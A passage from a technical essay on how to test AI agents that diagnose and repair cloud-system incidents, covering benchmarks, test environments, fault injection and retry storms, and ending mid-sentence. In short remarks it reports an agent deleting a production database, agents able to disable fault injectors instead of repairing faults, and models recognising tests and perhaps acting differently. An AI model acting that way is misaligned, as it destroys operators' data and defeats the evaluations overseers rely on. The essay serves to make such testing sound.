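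Benchmarks have the same problem. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 possible fault-component pairs for SREGym, which has 90 validated problems. If each problem used a different pair, the benchmark would cover about 2.5 percent of them. Many of the remaining pairs may be so similar that testing them would add little. But a score on the 90 problems estimates performance on all 3,623 pairs only if those problems are representative, and running them more times would not make them so.

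### What pairwise testing leaves out

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of scenarios by covering combinations of a few factors instead of all of them. In its most common form, pairwise testing, every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. A small example with three factors has eight possible scenarios, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Faulty service | Load | Noise |
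|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkout | Normal | Off |
| 2 | Checkout | High | On |
| 3 | Orders database | Normal | On |
| 4 | Orders database | High | Off |

The four tests pair the orders database with both loads and both noise settings, and high load with noise both on and off. But no test combines a faulty orders database, high load and noise. Suppose high load makes the database answer slowly, a brief network disturbance makes it look dead, and the agent then restarts it in the middle of a repair. All four tests would pass despite this flaw.

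For the shop's 1,200 single-fault scenarios, pairwise testing needs 200 tests, because each of the 20 faults must be tested on each of the ten services. Each combination of fault and service is then tested under only one load and one noise setting. Covering every combination of any three factors would include the database example, but it takes 600 tests, half of the full set.

When each test has two faults, the saving from pairwise testing depends on what counts as a factor. If testers treat a fault and the service it affects as one value, such as "wrong port in the checkout", pairwise testing has to include all 19,900 pairs of such values. If they treat the two faults and the two affected services as four separate factors, about 400 tests are enough, but those tests contain at most 400 of the 19,900 pairs, or about 2 percent. They pair every kind of fault with every other kind, but may never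 combine a full disk in the orders database with a wrong port in the checkout.

Pairwise testing makes sense when most failures depend on one or two factors, but large outages often depend on more. The DynamoDB outage of 2025, for example, required three events in a particular order. Pairwise tests also include timing only if testers make it a factor.

### No agreed standard, and the case for weighting

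A review published in August 2026 found no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Aviation has such a standard for code, DO-178C, which sets the coverage required at each level of risk. For agents, the 2026 proposals count different things. The same test suite could cover most of an agent's tools, but few of the forbidden pairs and less than half of the written instructions. Its developers could truthfully publish whichever figure looks best, and a customer could not compare it with another company's.

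Even with an agreed list, a plain percentage gives every entry the same weight. Weighting entries by severity would partly fix this. If delete_volume has a weight of 10 and each of the other tools a weight of 1, the shop's tool coverage falls from 0.83 to 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. Bhardwaj allows weights only for his five measures as a whole, so delete_volume would still count as one tool among six.

The same idea works for scenarios. Suppose the shop gives a scenario a weight of 1 if a mistake would lose a few minutes of sales, 10 if it would cause a long outage, and 100 if it could destroy orders.

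| Worst likely result | Scenarios | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of lost sales | 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Long outage | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Lost orders | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

A suite that runs only the 1,100 mild scenarios covers 92 percent of all 1,200 scenarios by number but 28 percent by weight. The other 100 account for the remaining 72 percent of the weight, so a team with little time should start with those.

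Severity can also determine where to use pairwise testing. The shop could run all 120 single-fault scenarios for the orders database, covering every combination of fault, load and noise. Pairwise testing of the other nine services would add 180 tests, for a total of 300, a quarter of the full set.

The weights are judgments, and the harm in a scenario depends on what the agent does as well as on the fault. At PocketOS, the agent was reportedly working on a practice copy when it deleted the production database, so a tester might have given that task the lowest weight. If the shop's agent can call delete_volume in every scenario, it could lose the orders in any of them. Limiting the tool to incidents that involve storage would make the low weights on the other scenarios easier to justify.

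## Choosing an environment for end-to-end tests

Each of the shop's 1,200 scenarios needs a system for the agent to work on. A recording takes the fewest resources. The tester fills the orders volume once on a test cluster, saves everything the agent might need to read, and lets any number of agents investigate the saved data. If an agent tries to delete the orders volume, the tester has found a dangerous decision. But the recording can't carry out the deletion, so the tester can't learn whether the agent would have noticed the lost orders afterwards. A live cluster would show that too, but the tester would have to restore it after every run.

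### What each environment can show

| Environment | What the agent can change | Can a run be repeated exactly? | Main cost | Failures it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded snapshot | Nothing | The system's answers can | One live run to record each incident, then very little | Harm from a repair, and anything after the recording ends |
| Simulated interface | Whatever the programmer modelled | The system's answers can, if the simulator uses no chance or timers | Writing the simulator and keeping it accurate | Any behavior that the programmer left out |
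| Live test cluster | Services, settings and test data | Only the starting point | Setup, warm-up and cleanup for every run | Most faults below the cluster, and effects of production scale |
| Virtual machines | The whole operating system | Only the starting point | More memory and a slower start than containers | Faults in physical hardware |
| Physical servers | Everything, including the software built into the hardware | Not reliably, because hardware wears | Machines, and people to reset them | Effects of a much larger installation |
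| Copy of a production application | The same software that customers use | Only the starting point | Engineers to build the copy and keep it current | Reactions of real customers and outside companies |

In every row, the model itself adds variation between runs. A snapshot always returns the same answer to a given query, but the agent may send different queries on its next run.

A simulated interface, unlike a snapshot, responds to the agent's changes. Ji and colleagues used a simulated Kubernetes command line, which was enough to show whether an agent acted on the right object. But if the programmer makes every simulated restart succeed, no test will show the orders database failing to restart during a repair.

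Containers on one machine share its operating system, so testing whether an agent can repair a server that no longer starts requires virtual machines, each of which runs its own. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, some of which use virtual machines. Testing faults in the equipment itself requires physical servers. A virtual machine has no breaker, for example, so it could not reproduce the British data center's outage.

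Testers can also combine these environments. For every trial of Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues start a new virtual machine, set up a small Kubernetes cluster on it and install a full application. With 3,000 trials of up to an hour each, the agents' working time alone could reach 3,000 machine-hours.

### Replaying a frozen incident

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, built snapshots that an agent can query step by step. The current version has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41. They make each case as follows:

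1. A language model writes a plan for injecting a fault. The software resets a live four-machine cluster, confirms that it is healthy and carries out the plan.
2. A checking program confirms that the fault took effect. Kubernetes can hide a fault, for example by starting a pod on another machine when the plan has closed off only one. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of 800 plans because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms.
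3. While the incident is fresh, the software runs 12 diagnostic tools with the arguments that make sense for the case, and saves the responses. This gives an average of 599 responses per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket.
4. During a test, the agent calls the same tools as if the cluster were still running, and the interface returns the saved responses.

Each case takes up less than 10 megabytes. Running eleven models on all 754 cases means about 8,300 investigations, none of which needs a cluster. Recording an incident still takes at least one live run, so this approach saves cluster time only if the cases are reused.

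The main weakness of recorded data is that a query nobody recorded returns an error or an empty result. An agent might take an empty list of pods to mean that no pods exist. To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the tools could supply every fact they considered necessary for the diagnosis.

A diagnosis counts as correct if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. GLM-5.1 did best on OnlineBoutique, with an average of 78 percent correct, and GPT-5 did best on TrainTicket, with 68 percent. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88 percent of the easy faults and 89 percent of the medium ones but none of the hard ones, such as network delays that leave every pod looking healthy. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on those hard faults, diagnosing 29 percent.

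The recordings also let Wang and colleagues check what an agent had established before answering. In one TrainTicket case, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections, confirmed that the address was unreachable and correctly reported that the port was wrong, but it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. GPT-5 gave correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence in 33.1 percent of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4 percent of TrainTicket cases. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations by three models and judged that 95 had real gaps. The other five had reached the answer by a valid route that the scoring did not count. An agent can pass a diagnosis test without finding the correct port, but it would need that number to repair the fault.

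Fixed incidents are particularly good for comparing two versions of an agent, because both versions face the same faults at the same severity. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a plain ReAct loop and in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On TrainTicket, correct diagnoses rose from 55 percent with ReAct to 67 percent with Codex, and complete evidence rose from 38 to 81 percent, but the agent also used more text tokens per case, about 205,000 instead of 129,000. Chance in the model's output may explain part of the difference.

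They also tested giving agents notes on similar past cases, which the agent in the 3:47 a.m. incident relied on. When three models had records of three successful investigations with similar symptoms, their average rose from 70 to 79 percent on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58 to 56 percent on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past case can also mislead the agent.

Cloud-OpsBench has only one fault per case and no repairs. Each recording starts when the software confirms that the system is healthy, shortly before it injects the fault, so testers can't use Cloud-OpsBench for incidents that require weeks of history to recognize.

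### Incidents with no fault, and lists of suspects

Production alerts also fire when nothing is broken. The shop's memory use might jump every night because a backup is running, and the right response is to leave the system alone. ORCA-bench (Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases. According to Fu and colleagues, 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain no fault. Of the 13 benchmarks they compare, only ORCA-bench fully covers cases where changing nothing is correct, and AIOpsLab covers them in part. The weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible root cause in 40 percent of its reports. Because the tasks use recorded data, they show whether an agent reports a fault that doesn't exist, but not whether it would then "repair" a healthy system.

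Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives the agent a recorded Kubernetes incident as a set of files to search with ordinary shell commands. It has 59 tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that models can't have seen them in training. The agent reads only saved data and repairs nothing, although the launch article describes the work as diagnosing "live systems".

The agent submits a list of the components it holds responsible. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that are true causes. For an incident with two causes, an agent that lists both and two healthy components scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and an agent that lists only one of the causes scores 0. Penalizing extra components is useful for safety because an agent with permission to make repairs may change everything on its list.

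Taking more turns did not reliably lead to higher scores. At the launch in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 46 percent with an average of 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent at $5.38 per task, so three attempts at all 59 tasks would cost about $950. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page. GPT-6 Astra needed the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but was not among the top three.

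### The early live systems

In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues described one of the first live environments for language-model agents. The environment installs a demonstration application, such as a social network or a hotel booking service, on a running cluster, then generates user traffic and injects a fault. The agent sends its requests to an orchestrator, a program that checks them, carries them out and returns the results.

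The orchestrator is also meant to stop agents from causing unintended disruption, which protects the test system but complicates safety testing. If the shop's agent tries to delete the orders volume and the orchestrator blocks the request, the orders survive because of a guard that may not exist in production. The tester should therefore record every blocked request as well as the final state, and run the agent behind the same harness it will have in production.

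Clark and colleagues raise two other objections. Agents with a different design have to be adapted to the orchestrator before testing. AIOpsLab also splits an incident into detection, localization, diagnosis and repair and scores each one separately, but in a real incident an early mistake affects everything that follows.

Many of the scores still quoted for these systems are old. The *AIOpsLab* conference slides (2025) give 59 percent for the best agent and 15 percent for one using GPT-3.5. In late 2025, Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark listed mostly GPT-4 agents, the best of which averaged 79 percent. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), which also includes security and cost management scenarios, reports that agents resolved only 11.4 percent of the reliability incidents.

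More recent figures come from Clark and colleagues, who moved 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench to their own live system. The table lists the top three results on each set of problems.

| Problems | Environment | What counts as success | Leading results | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-OpsBench, OnlineBoutique | Snapshot | Correct component and fault type | GLM-5.1 78%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 73%, Qwen3.5-27B 72% | 2026 |
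| Cloud-OpsBench, TrainTicket | Snapshot | Correct component and fault type | GPT-5 68%, Qwen3.5-Plus 64%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63% | 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | Snapshot | Share of true causes on the list, or zero if one is missing | GPT-5.6 Sol 56.2%, Step 5 Preview 55.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.5% | November 2026 |
| 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | Live cluster, without added noise | Correct diagnosis and working repair in one run | STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 63.7%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.8%, Codex with GPT-5.4 57.8% | 2026 |

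Scores on the live problems and Cloud-OpsBench are similar, although the live problems define success more strictly. The table doesn't show which environment is harder, because the agents, models and faults also differ. Neither environment has results for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does a snapshot remove the skill under test?

Clark and colleagues argue that testers should use live systems because snapshots, such as those in Cloud-OpsBench, reduce troubleshooting to sorting through logs. They think a benchmark should measure an agent's ability to form hypotheses, probe the system and watch how it responds over time, and that a snapshot can't test this.

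Wang and colleagues see the variation in live systems as the bigger problem. The same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on traffic, where Kubernetes places the pods and how many requests are being retried. If two agents meet the fault in separate runs, the one with the better score may have had an easier incident. Repeating the runs gives a fairer average, but the two agents still never see the same evidence.

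Each group is defending its own benchmark, and Clark and colleagues overstate part of their case. An agent on Cloud-OpsBench still has to form a hypothesis to decide which service to examine next. Even on their live system, 60 to 72 percent of the agents' tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands. A snapshot can handle such calls if someone recorded the responses. It can't run the temporary containers that Codex started inside the cluster to test network connections, or show whether an error returns a minute after a restart.

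Their argument is stronger for repairs. When an agent on their system had correctly diagnosed a failure, its repair succeeded in only 68 to 89 percent of runs, depending on the agent and on whether there was noise. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still succeeded in 22 to 62 percent. Some agents applied a standard remedy that happened to work, and others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Without noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, and each extra attempt on a live system can do damage. A diagnosis score from a snapshot therefore predicts repairs poorly, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

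The shop can get more safety information from snapshots than these benchmarks do. The tester gives the agent all six tools and ends the run at its first request to change something. In the full-disk incident, a request to delete the orders volume is a clear failure, and the tester can detect it without a live cluster. The run has to end at the first such request because the saved data would not reflect the change. An agent that restarted the checkout would keep seeing the old failure and might try something more drastic than it would on a real system.

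A first request that looks sensible does not justify letting the agent act alone. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an agent's authority should grow only after tests at the same level of authority show recovery with acceptable side effects. By this standard, good results on snapshots could support giving the shop's agent read_metrics and read_logs, but permission to use restart_service would require tests in which services really restart.

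### What makes a test system realistic

A cluster with real pods can still differ too much from production to expose a bad repair. Incident-Arena uses three applications. Two are open-source applications that businesses run in production, including the online shop platform Saleor. The third is a chat system that Fu and colleagues built. Most of the preparation is adding what the published code lacks.

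The environment first needs user traffic, because failures can go unnoticed without it. If the agent scales the checkout service to zero on an idle cluster, no payment fails and the error rate stays at zero. Fu and colleagues generate traffic with peaks and quiet periods. They also measure response times and error rates on the healthy system beforehand, as a baseline for judging repairs.

The environment also needs stored data, because if the orders database is empty, the invariant that no order disappears holds whatever the agent deletes. Made-up orders are enough for many tests. A shop that copies its real orders should first remove names and addresses, because the harness sends what the agent reads to the model's provider.

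The test system also needs several services that depend on one another. On OnlineBoutique, every model that Wang and colleagues tested was better at finding the faulty component than at naming the type of fault. TrainTicket has more services and shared databases, so one broken database causes errors in the logs of healthy services. On TrainTicket, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right type of fault but gave a wrong component, or none, in about 15 percent of cases. In such a case, an agent with restart_service might restart a working checkout service while the database stays broken.

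The shop should give its agent a test account with exactly the same permissions as the production account, and compare the two lists of permissions before each series of tests. If the test account has more permissions, the agent may pass by using a command it won't have in production. If it has fewer, the test may not show damage that the agent could do in production. SREGym lets agents run any Kubernetes command, and InfraBench gives them full administrator access. Incident-Arena varies access by task. Some agents get only a few diagnostic and repair functions, some get a restricted shell on selected pods, and some can edit the source code and rebuild the application.

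Engineers who operate a service often have its source code, and some faults are hard to confirm without it. In one Cloud-OpsBench case, an agent correctly blamed slow responses on a delay in the product catalog's code but never opened the file, which contained an explicit three-second pause. The tester could count this as a gap in the investigation only because the agent had tools for reading code. For applications with public code, Fu and colleagues block code-hosting sites, where an agent could compare the faulty version with the original. If the shop's agent has the full change history in production, the test copy should include it too, without a last entry that reveals the planted fault.

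### When the model recognizes the test

These details also affect whether the model can tell that it is in a test. If it can, it may be more careful than it would be in production, or less careful because nothing real is at stake, and the tester would then be measuring the wrong behavior.

Needham and colleagues (2025), whom Fu and colleagues cite, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognize evaluations with an AUC of 0.83. Given one test and one case of real use, each picked at random, the model rates the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at this. The figure doesn't show how often a model acts differently when it recognizes a test.

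Infrastructure tests in 2026 still contained clues that could reveal the test or the fault. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that models that investigate for too long tend to list the fault-injection machinery among the causes, including the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for breaking systems on purpose. The report does not say whether those models concluded that they were being tested or changed their behavior. In one published task, the root cause is a network rule called "frontend-block-all-ports", which gives away the fault, in a namespace called "otel-demo", which suggests a demonstration.

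According to Clark and colleagues, the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods, so an agent can find one and switch it off instead of repairing the fault. SREGym hides its injectors behind a proxy, a program that forwards the agent's requests and leaves the injectors out of what the agent sees. Fu and colleagues also check the instructions for clues, removing formatting and phrases typical of AI-written text and telling the agent only what it needs to start work.

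The shop can check whether such clues matter by running the same incidents in two versions, one with names like "demo" and "test-shop" and the other with names that look like production. If the agent asks for forbidden deletions more often in one version, results from the other poorly predict what it will do in real use. Equal rates are less conclusive, because both versions may share a clue the tester overlooked.

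### Isolation needs its own test

A closer copy of production can do more harm if it is still connected to real systems. The shop's configuration files contain the address of its card processor and may contain the password for the real orders database. If the tester copies them unchanged, an agent that retries failed payments during a test might charge real customers.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached three real organizations. A setting meant to isolate the test system is therefore not enough, and the tester also has to check the isolation by trying to get out of the system.

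Fu and colleagues restrict the agent's network access in several ways. The agent's pod has no direct internet access, and its requests go through a proxy that allows only the model provider and sites for installing software. Other rules block direct connections to IP addresses and prevent the pod from looking up external domain names. The proxy allows wider access while trusted software sets up the machine, then switches to the strict rules before the agent starts.

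The shop could test a similar arrangement with a small server of its own outside the test network. From the agent's pod, a script tries to reach that server by name, by IP address and through the proxy. It also tries each password it can find in the test system against a harmless read-only function in production. Every attempt should fail. The script has to run after the switch to the strict rules, and again whenever someone changes the network, the configuration or the agent's tools. The tester should also contact the outside server once from a machine that is allowed to reach it. Otherwise, an empty log might only mean the server was off.

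## Injecting faults, noise and overlapping incidents

Once the test system is isolated, the tester can inject faults into it. The tester needs to choose them carefully, because a bad choice can make a good agent fail or let an agent that does nothing pass.

### From an incident record to a working test

The shop's records might include a release that connected the checkout to the orders database on the wrong port. A tester can turn this incident into a test in five steps:

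1. Select the fault from the incident records, noting what caused the failure and which repair ended it.
2. Start user traffic, confirm that the shop is healthy, and inject the fault the way it originally arrived, here by releasing a version with the wrong port.
3. Confirm that the failure appears, meaning that payments fail and the alert fires. Then leave the system alone for the length of a normal run. If the failure ends by itself, an agent that does nothing will pass.
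4. Confirm that a correct repair works. A script calls roll_back_release through the harness with the agent's credentials, and payments have to recover.
5. Reset the system, then record the software versions and the random seed. The seed is the number from which the injector derives its random choices, such as which service to break and when, so the same seed gives the same choices.

Step 4 sometimes shows that the agent can't make the repair. For example, if the wrong port number is in a separate configuration file, a rollback doesn't help because the previous release reads the same number, and none of the agent's six tools can change it. The test is still useful, but the correct response is now to page an engineer. The tester should also try a likely wrong repair, such as a restart. If a restart ends the failure, the test can't distinguish an agent that found the cause from one that restarts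 everything.

Testers can also use incident records to decide how many faults of each kind to inject. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) sorted a large cloud service's high-severity incidents by cause. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the same proportions when they draw faults for their benchmark from a catalog of 700.

| Cause | Share of incidents | Example from the catalog |
|---|---|---|
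| Code bug | 27.0% | A new check reads only the whole-number part of a price and rejects everything under one dollar |
| Failed dependency | 16.4% | A service that others call becomes slow or unreachable |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | A machine runs out of processor time or network ports |
| Deployment | 13.2% | A deployment names an image version that doesn't exist |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | Traffic goes to a new port while the service still listens on the old one |
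| Database or network | 10.5% | A service's network name stops working |
| Authentication | 4.6% | A password for a shared cache stops working |

These shares come from one provider's incidents in 2020 and 2021, so the shop should prefer its own records if it has enough. A schedule that follows either set of proportions will rarely include incidents that could destroy the orders, so the shop has to add them deliberately.

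Clark and colleagues want software faults to be realistic mistakes, such as a port number that someone forgot to update, instead of randomly generated values. A random string in place of the port number would be easy to spot. Fu and colleagues make the faults in Incident-Arena's 20 tasks adjustable, so a tester can run the same task with different values. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by remembering a published answer.

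### Defects and symptoms

Engineers have long used chaos engineering tools to test whether running systems cope with killed pods, dropped network packets or slowed processors. These faults are symptoms, and they often leave an agent with nothing to repair. When a tool kills a checkout pod, for example, Kubernetes starts another from the same deployment and the incident ends. If the tool keeps killing the replacements, the only lasting fix is to stop the tool.

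The misspelled image name in SREGym also leaves a service without a working pod, but the agent can find and correct the wrong value in the deployment. Clark and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks should inject defects. They count six of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios as relying on the chaos tool Chaos Mesh. Another benchmark, MicroRemed, takes all its faults from Chaos Mesh.

An agent can sometimes repair a failure that a chaos tool created. If the tool runs a program that takes up most of a machine's processor time, for example, moving the shop's pods to a different machine would be a real repair. Tian and colleagues label 273 of their 700 faults "chaos tests", but these include wrong image versions and services scaled to zero, both of which an agent can fix. Step 4 of the procedure shows whether the agent has an action that ends the failure, whatever the fault is called.

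Some real defects occur at a lower level of the system than the agent usually examines. In one SREGym problem, reads from a machine's disk fail intermittently and the databases on that machine crash. STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex each tried it three times without noise. No diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1, and none identified the mechanism. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling, and never suggested checking the disk. A tester who plants such a fault should first confirm that an engineer's usual disk checks would reveal it, because a simulated disk error may leave no trace in the disk's health records.

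### Code changes that pass their unit tests

Code and configuration bugs together caused 39.5 percent of the incidents in Ghosh and colleagues' study. To imitate such bugs, Tian and colleagues write plausible new features or cleanups by hand, each with a wrong assumption about existing data or the code that calls it. Every faulty change passes the service's automatic style checks and unit tests before the normal release process installs it. The agent can respond by rolling back the release, changing a setting or correcting the code.

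Ordinary requests must reach the defect, so Tian and colleagues reject any change that fails only on an input made for the benchmark. They then compare five minutes before the change with five minutes after it. A particular error message must be absent before and present after. The change must also cause at least one of the following:

- an average of four server errors a minute
- ten new error entries a minute in the logs
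- a restart of the service

An error message alone doesn't prove that the new version is running, so they also check that text from the change appears in the new image and in no earlier one. Finally, they remove the fault and confirm that the service recovers and the message disappears.

These checks test each fault alone and for only five minutes. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may stay hidden when others are active or become visible only later. One of their trial faults was too mild to set off any alert. An agent that relies on alerts can't find such a fault, so the tester has to decide whether finding it is part of the agent's job.

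### Noise

SREGym imitates the noise of a production system by picking two disturbances every five minutes and running each for two minutes. A disturbance might pause an unrelated pod, delay some network traffic or put load on a machine, and the system recovers from each by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Working repair, without → with noise | Both in one run, without → with noise |
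|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6% | 75.6 → 76.3% | 60.7 → 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5% | 78.5 → 61.1% | 54.8 → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3% | 63.7 → 61.9% | 53.3 → 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1% | 40.4 → 41.9% | 27.4 → 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues published these results in 2026. Each figure covers 270 runs, three for each of 90 problems, so changes of one or two points mean little. Noise clearly lowered the share of correct diagnoses for the three stronger combinations. Noise affected repairs less, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often reached the 30-minute time limit.

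In the recorded runs, agents tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality and read later evidence as support for it, which may explain why diagnosis suffers. In one problem, someone had set a wrong password on a database, and a service crashed because it could not log in. The agents saw that the service could reach the database over the network but could not open a working connection, which points to a login problem. Many still blamed the container's low memory limit. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times but still blamed memory.

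Agents can also be distracted without injected noise. In another problem, the frontend of a demonstration shop was missing a setting. STRATUS focused on a different service with a low memory limit, Claude Code focused on the tracing system, and neither examined the frontend in any run.

For safety, the tester also needs to know what the agent did to components that were noisy but had no fault. If the shop's agent repairs the checkout but first restarts the orders database because of a two-minute network delay, the run could still count as a full success under a success rate like SREGym's. The shop's test should therefore list every change to a component that had no fault. Such changes are easy to find in a run with only noise, where the correct response is to change nothing.

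### Concurrent and correlated failures

Failures are concurrent when independent faults cause them at the same time. One SREGym problem combines a wrong port, which makes users' requests fail, with a scheduling mistake that affects only a monitoring pod. The agent should fix the port first. If it repairs only the monitoring pod, it has fixed a real fault, but users' requests still fail.

Failures are correlated when several components fail together because they share a cause or a dependency. If the machine hosting the shop's checkout and orders database runs out of memory, both fail and several alerts fire. An agent that treats each alert as a separate incident may restart each service in turn, losing requests each time without fixing the memory shortage.

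Testers have to repeat steps 3 and 4 for each combination of faults. One fault can hide another, for example when a crashed checkout service stops sending requests to a misconfigured payment service. The order of repairs can also matter. Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to draw partial conclusions about compound failures.

### A retry storm that outlasts its trigger

A metastable failure continues after the event that started it has ended. The usual example is a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background interference cuts its capacity to 600. Callers whose requests go unanswered send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. The interference stops and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the overload continues.

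Clark and colleagues create a more extreme case in a hotel booking application:

1. They set the calls between services to time out after 50 milliseconds and allow 30 retries.
2. They raise the load to 3,000 requests a second, which leaves the application vulnerable.
3. They put the processors under brief stress. Calls now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so they time out and the callers retry all at once.

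Suppose one service calls another once per request, every call times out, and the caller retries immediately. Each request then produces 31 calls in about a second and a half. With 3,000 new requests every second, the second service receives

$$3{,}000 \times (1 + 30) = 93{,}000$$

calls a second. This is an upper limit, because a request stops producing retries as soon as one of its calls gets an answer in time. When the stress ends, the service can work as fast as before, but it has a long queue of calls that the callers have already abandoned. It spends its time answering these. New calls wait behind them for more than 50 milliseconds, time out and lead to more retries.

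A short disturbance doesn't always cause a retry storm. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any that have gone unanswered for four steps. After a small surge, the server clears the queue with its spare capacity of five requests per step. But if more than about 140 requests are waiting, the server needs over four steps to answer them, so clients resend new requests before it reaches them. At least 60 requests then arrive per step, and the queue keeps growing after the surge has ended.

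In this model, the failure doesn't occur if clients wait longer before each further retry (exponential backoff) or if servers answer first attempts before retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that limiting the number of retries is not enough by itself. Incident reports repeatedly describe drastic measures, such as restarting the whole system, as the only way to stop a storm once it has started. The shop's agent could discard the waiting calls by restarting the services that send the retries, but the short timeout would remain, and the next brief disturbance could start another storm.

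*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, points out that metastable failures are rare because the usual protections stop most problems. They make up a larger share of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues count at least four among 15 major AWS outages in a decade. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, and retries sustained more than half of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

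A tester who builds such a case needs three control runs. In the first, the application must stay healthy under high load without the stress. In the second, with the short timeout, it must keep failing after the stress ends. In the third, with a reasonable timeout and backoff, it must recover from the same stress. Without the third run, the tester can't tell whether the failure persists because of the retry setting or because the application has too little capacity.

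SREGym's metastable problems combine a bad application setting with a resource limit, such as a cap on processor time. Agents usually found the setting but almost never the limit, which produces no error message. In one run, Codex found the limit but then dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

In another problem, a bad setting made every service spend much of its time clearing unused memory. One agent never looked at the setting. It saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and blamed a network rule that didn't exist. It then tried to repair that rule instead of restarting the services.

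Clark and colleagues write that a proper repair has to remove the resource limit and restart the application. But they report runs in which agents corrected the setting, restarted the affected services and restored the system without finding the limit. Such a repair may last only until load next approaches the limit, so a tester has to keep monitoring the system after it recovers.

### Familiar and new kinds of failure

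SREGym's problems fall into three groups. Clark and colleagues took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, wrote 43 with similar faults in other applications or components, and wrote 13 with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults and retry storms. The table shows the share of runs that produced both a correct diagnosis and a working repair.

| Agent and model | 34 older problems | 43 similar problems | 13 new kinds | 13 new kinds, with noise |
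|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

Most agents did slightly better on the 43 newly written problems in the middle group than on the older ones. If they had done well on the older problems only because they had seen them in training, they should have done worse on the new ones. The kind of failure therefore seems to explain the drop better than whether the problem had been published before.

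However, each figure is based on only 39 runs across 13 problems. Claude Code's increase from 28.2 to 48.7 percent when noise was added means that 19 runs succeeded instead of 11. Clark and colleagues do not explain the increase, and it would be unwise to conclude that noise helps. The gap between old and new kinds of failure is much larger and appears for all four combinations.

Without noise, Claude Code repaired 74.4 percent of the new kinds of failure but correctly diagnosed only 38.5 percent. Ending a misdiagnosed failure helps customers in the short term, but the agent's report may send engineers to the wrong component.

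Newer agents may do better, as Cognition reports for Devin Oncall. Clark and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient to show that an agent can safely be given access to production. They caution that their noise is simpler than real noise and that their largest application has about 40 services, while big companies run thousands.

### Sixty faults in one run

SREGym gives the agent one problem at a time, along with a notice that something is wrong. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, about 60 faults arrive over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold. The run then continues for another 30 minutes without new faults. On average, about six faults are active at once, with up to 11 at the peak. The benchmark software removes each fault after four to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

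Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full history of alerts and any notes it saved earlier. The agent has 110 seconds to read, report and act before the benchmark stops it. The benchmark doesn't tell the agent when a fault occurs, and many alerts fit more than one fault. In the application with the most overlap, 76 percent of the alerts did.

The score follows each fault *f* through three stages:

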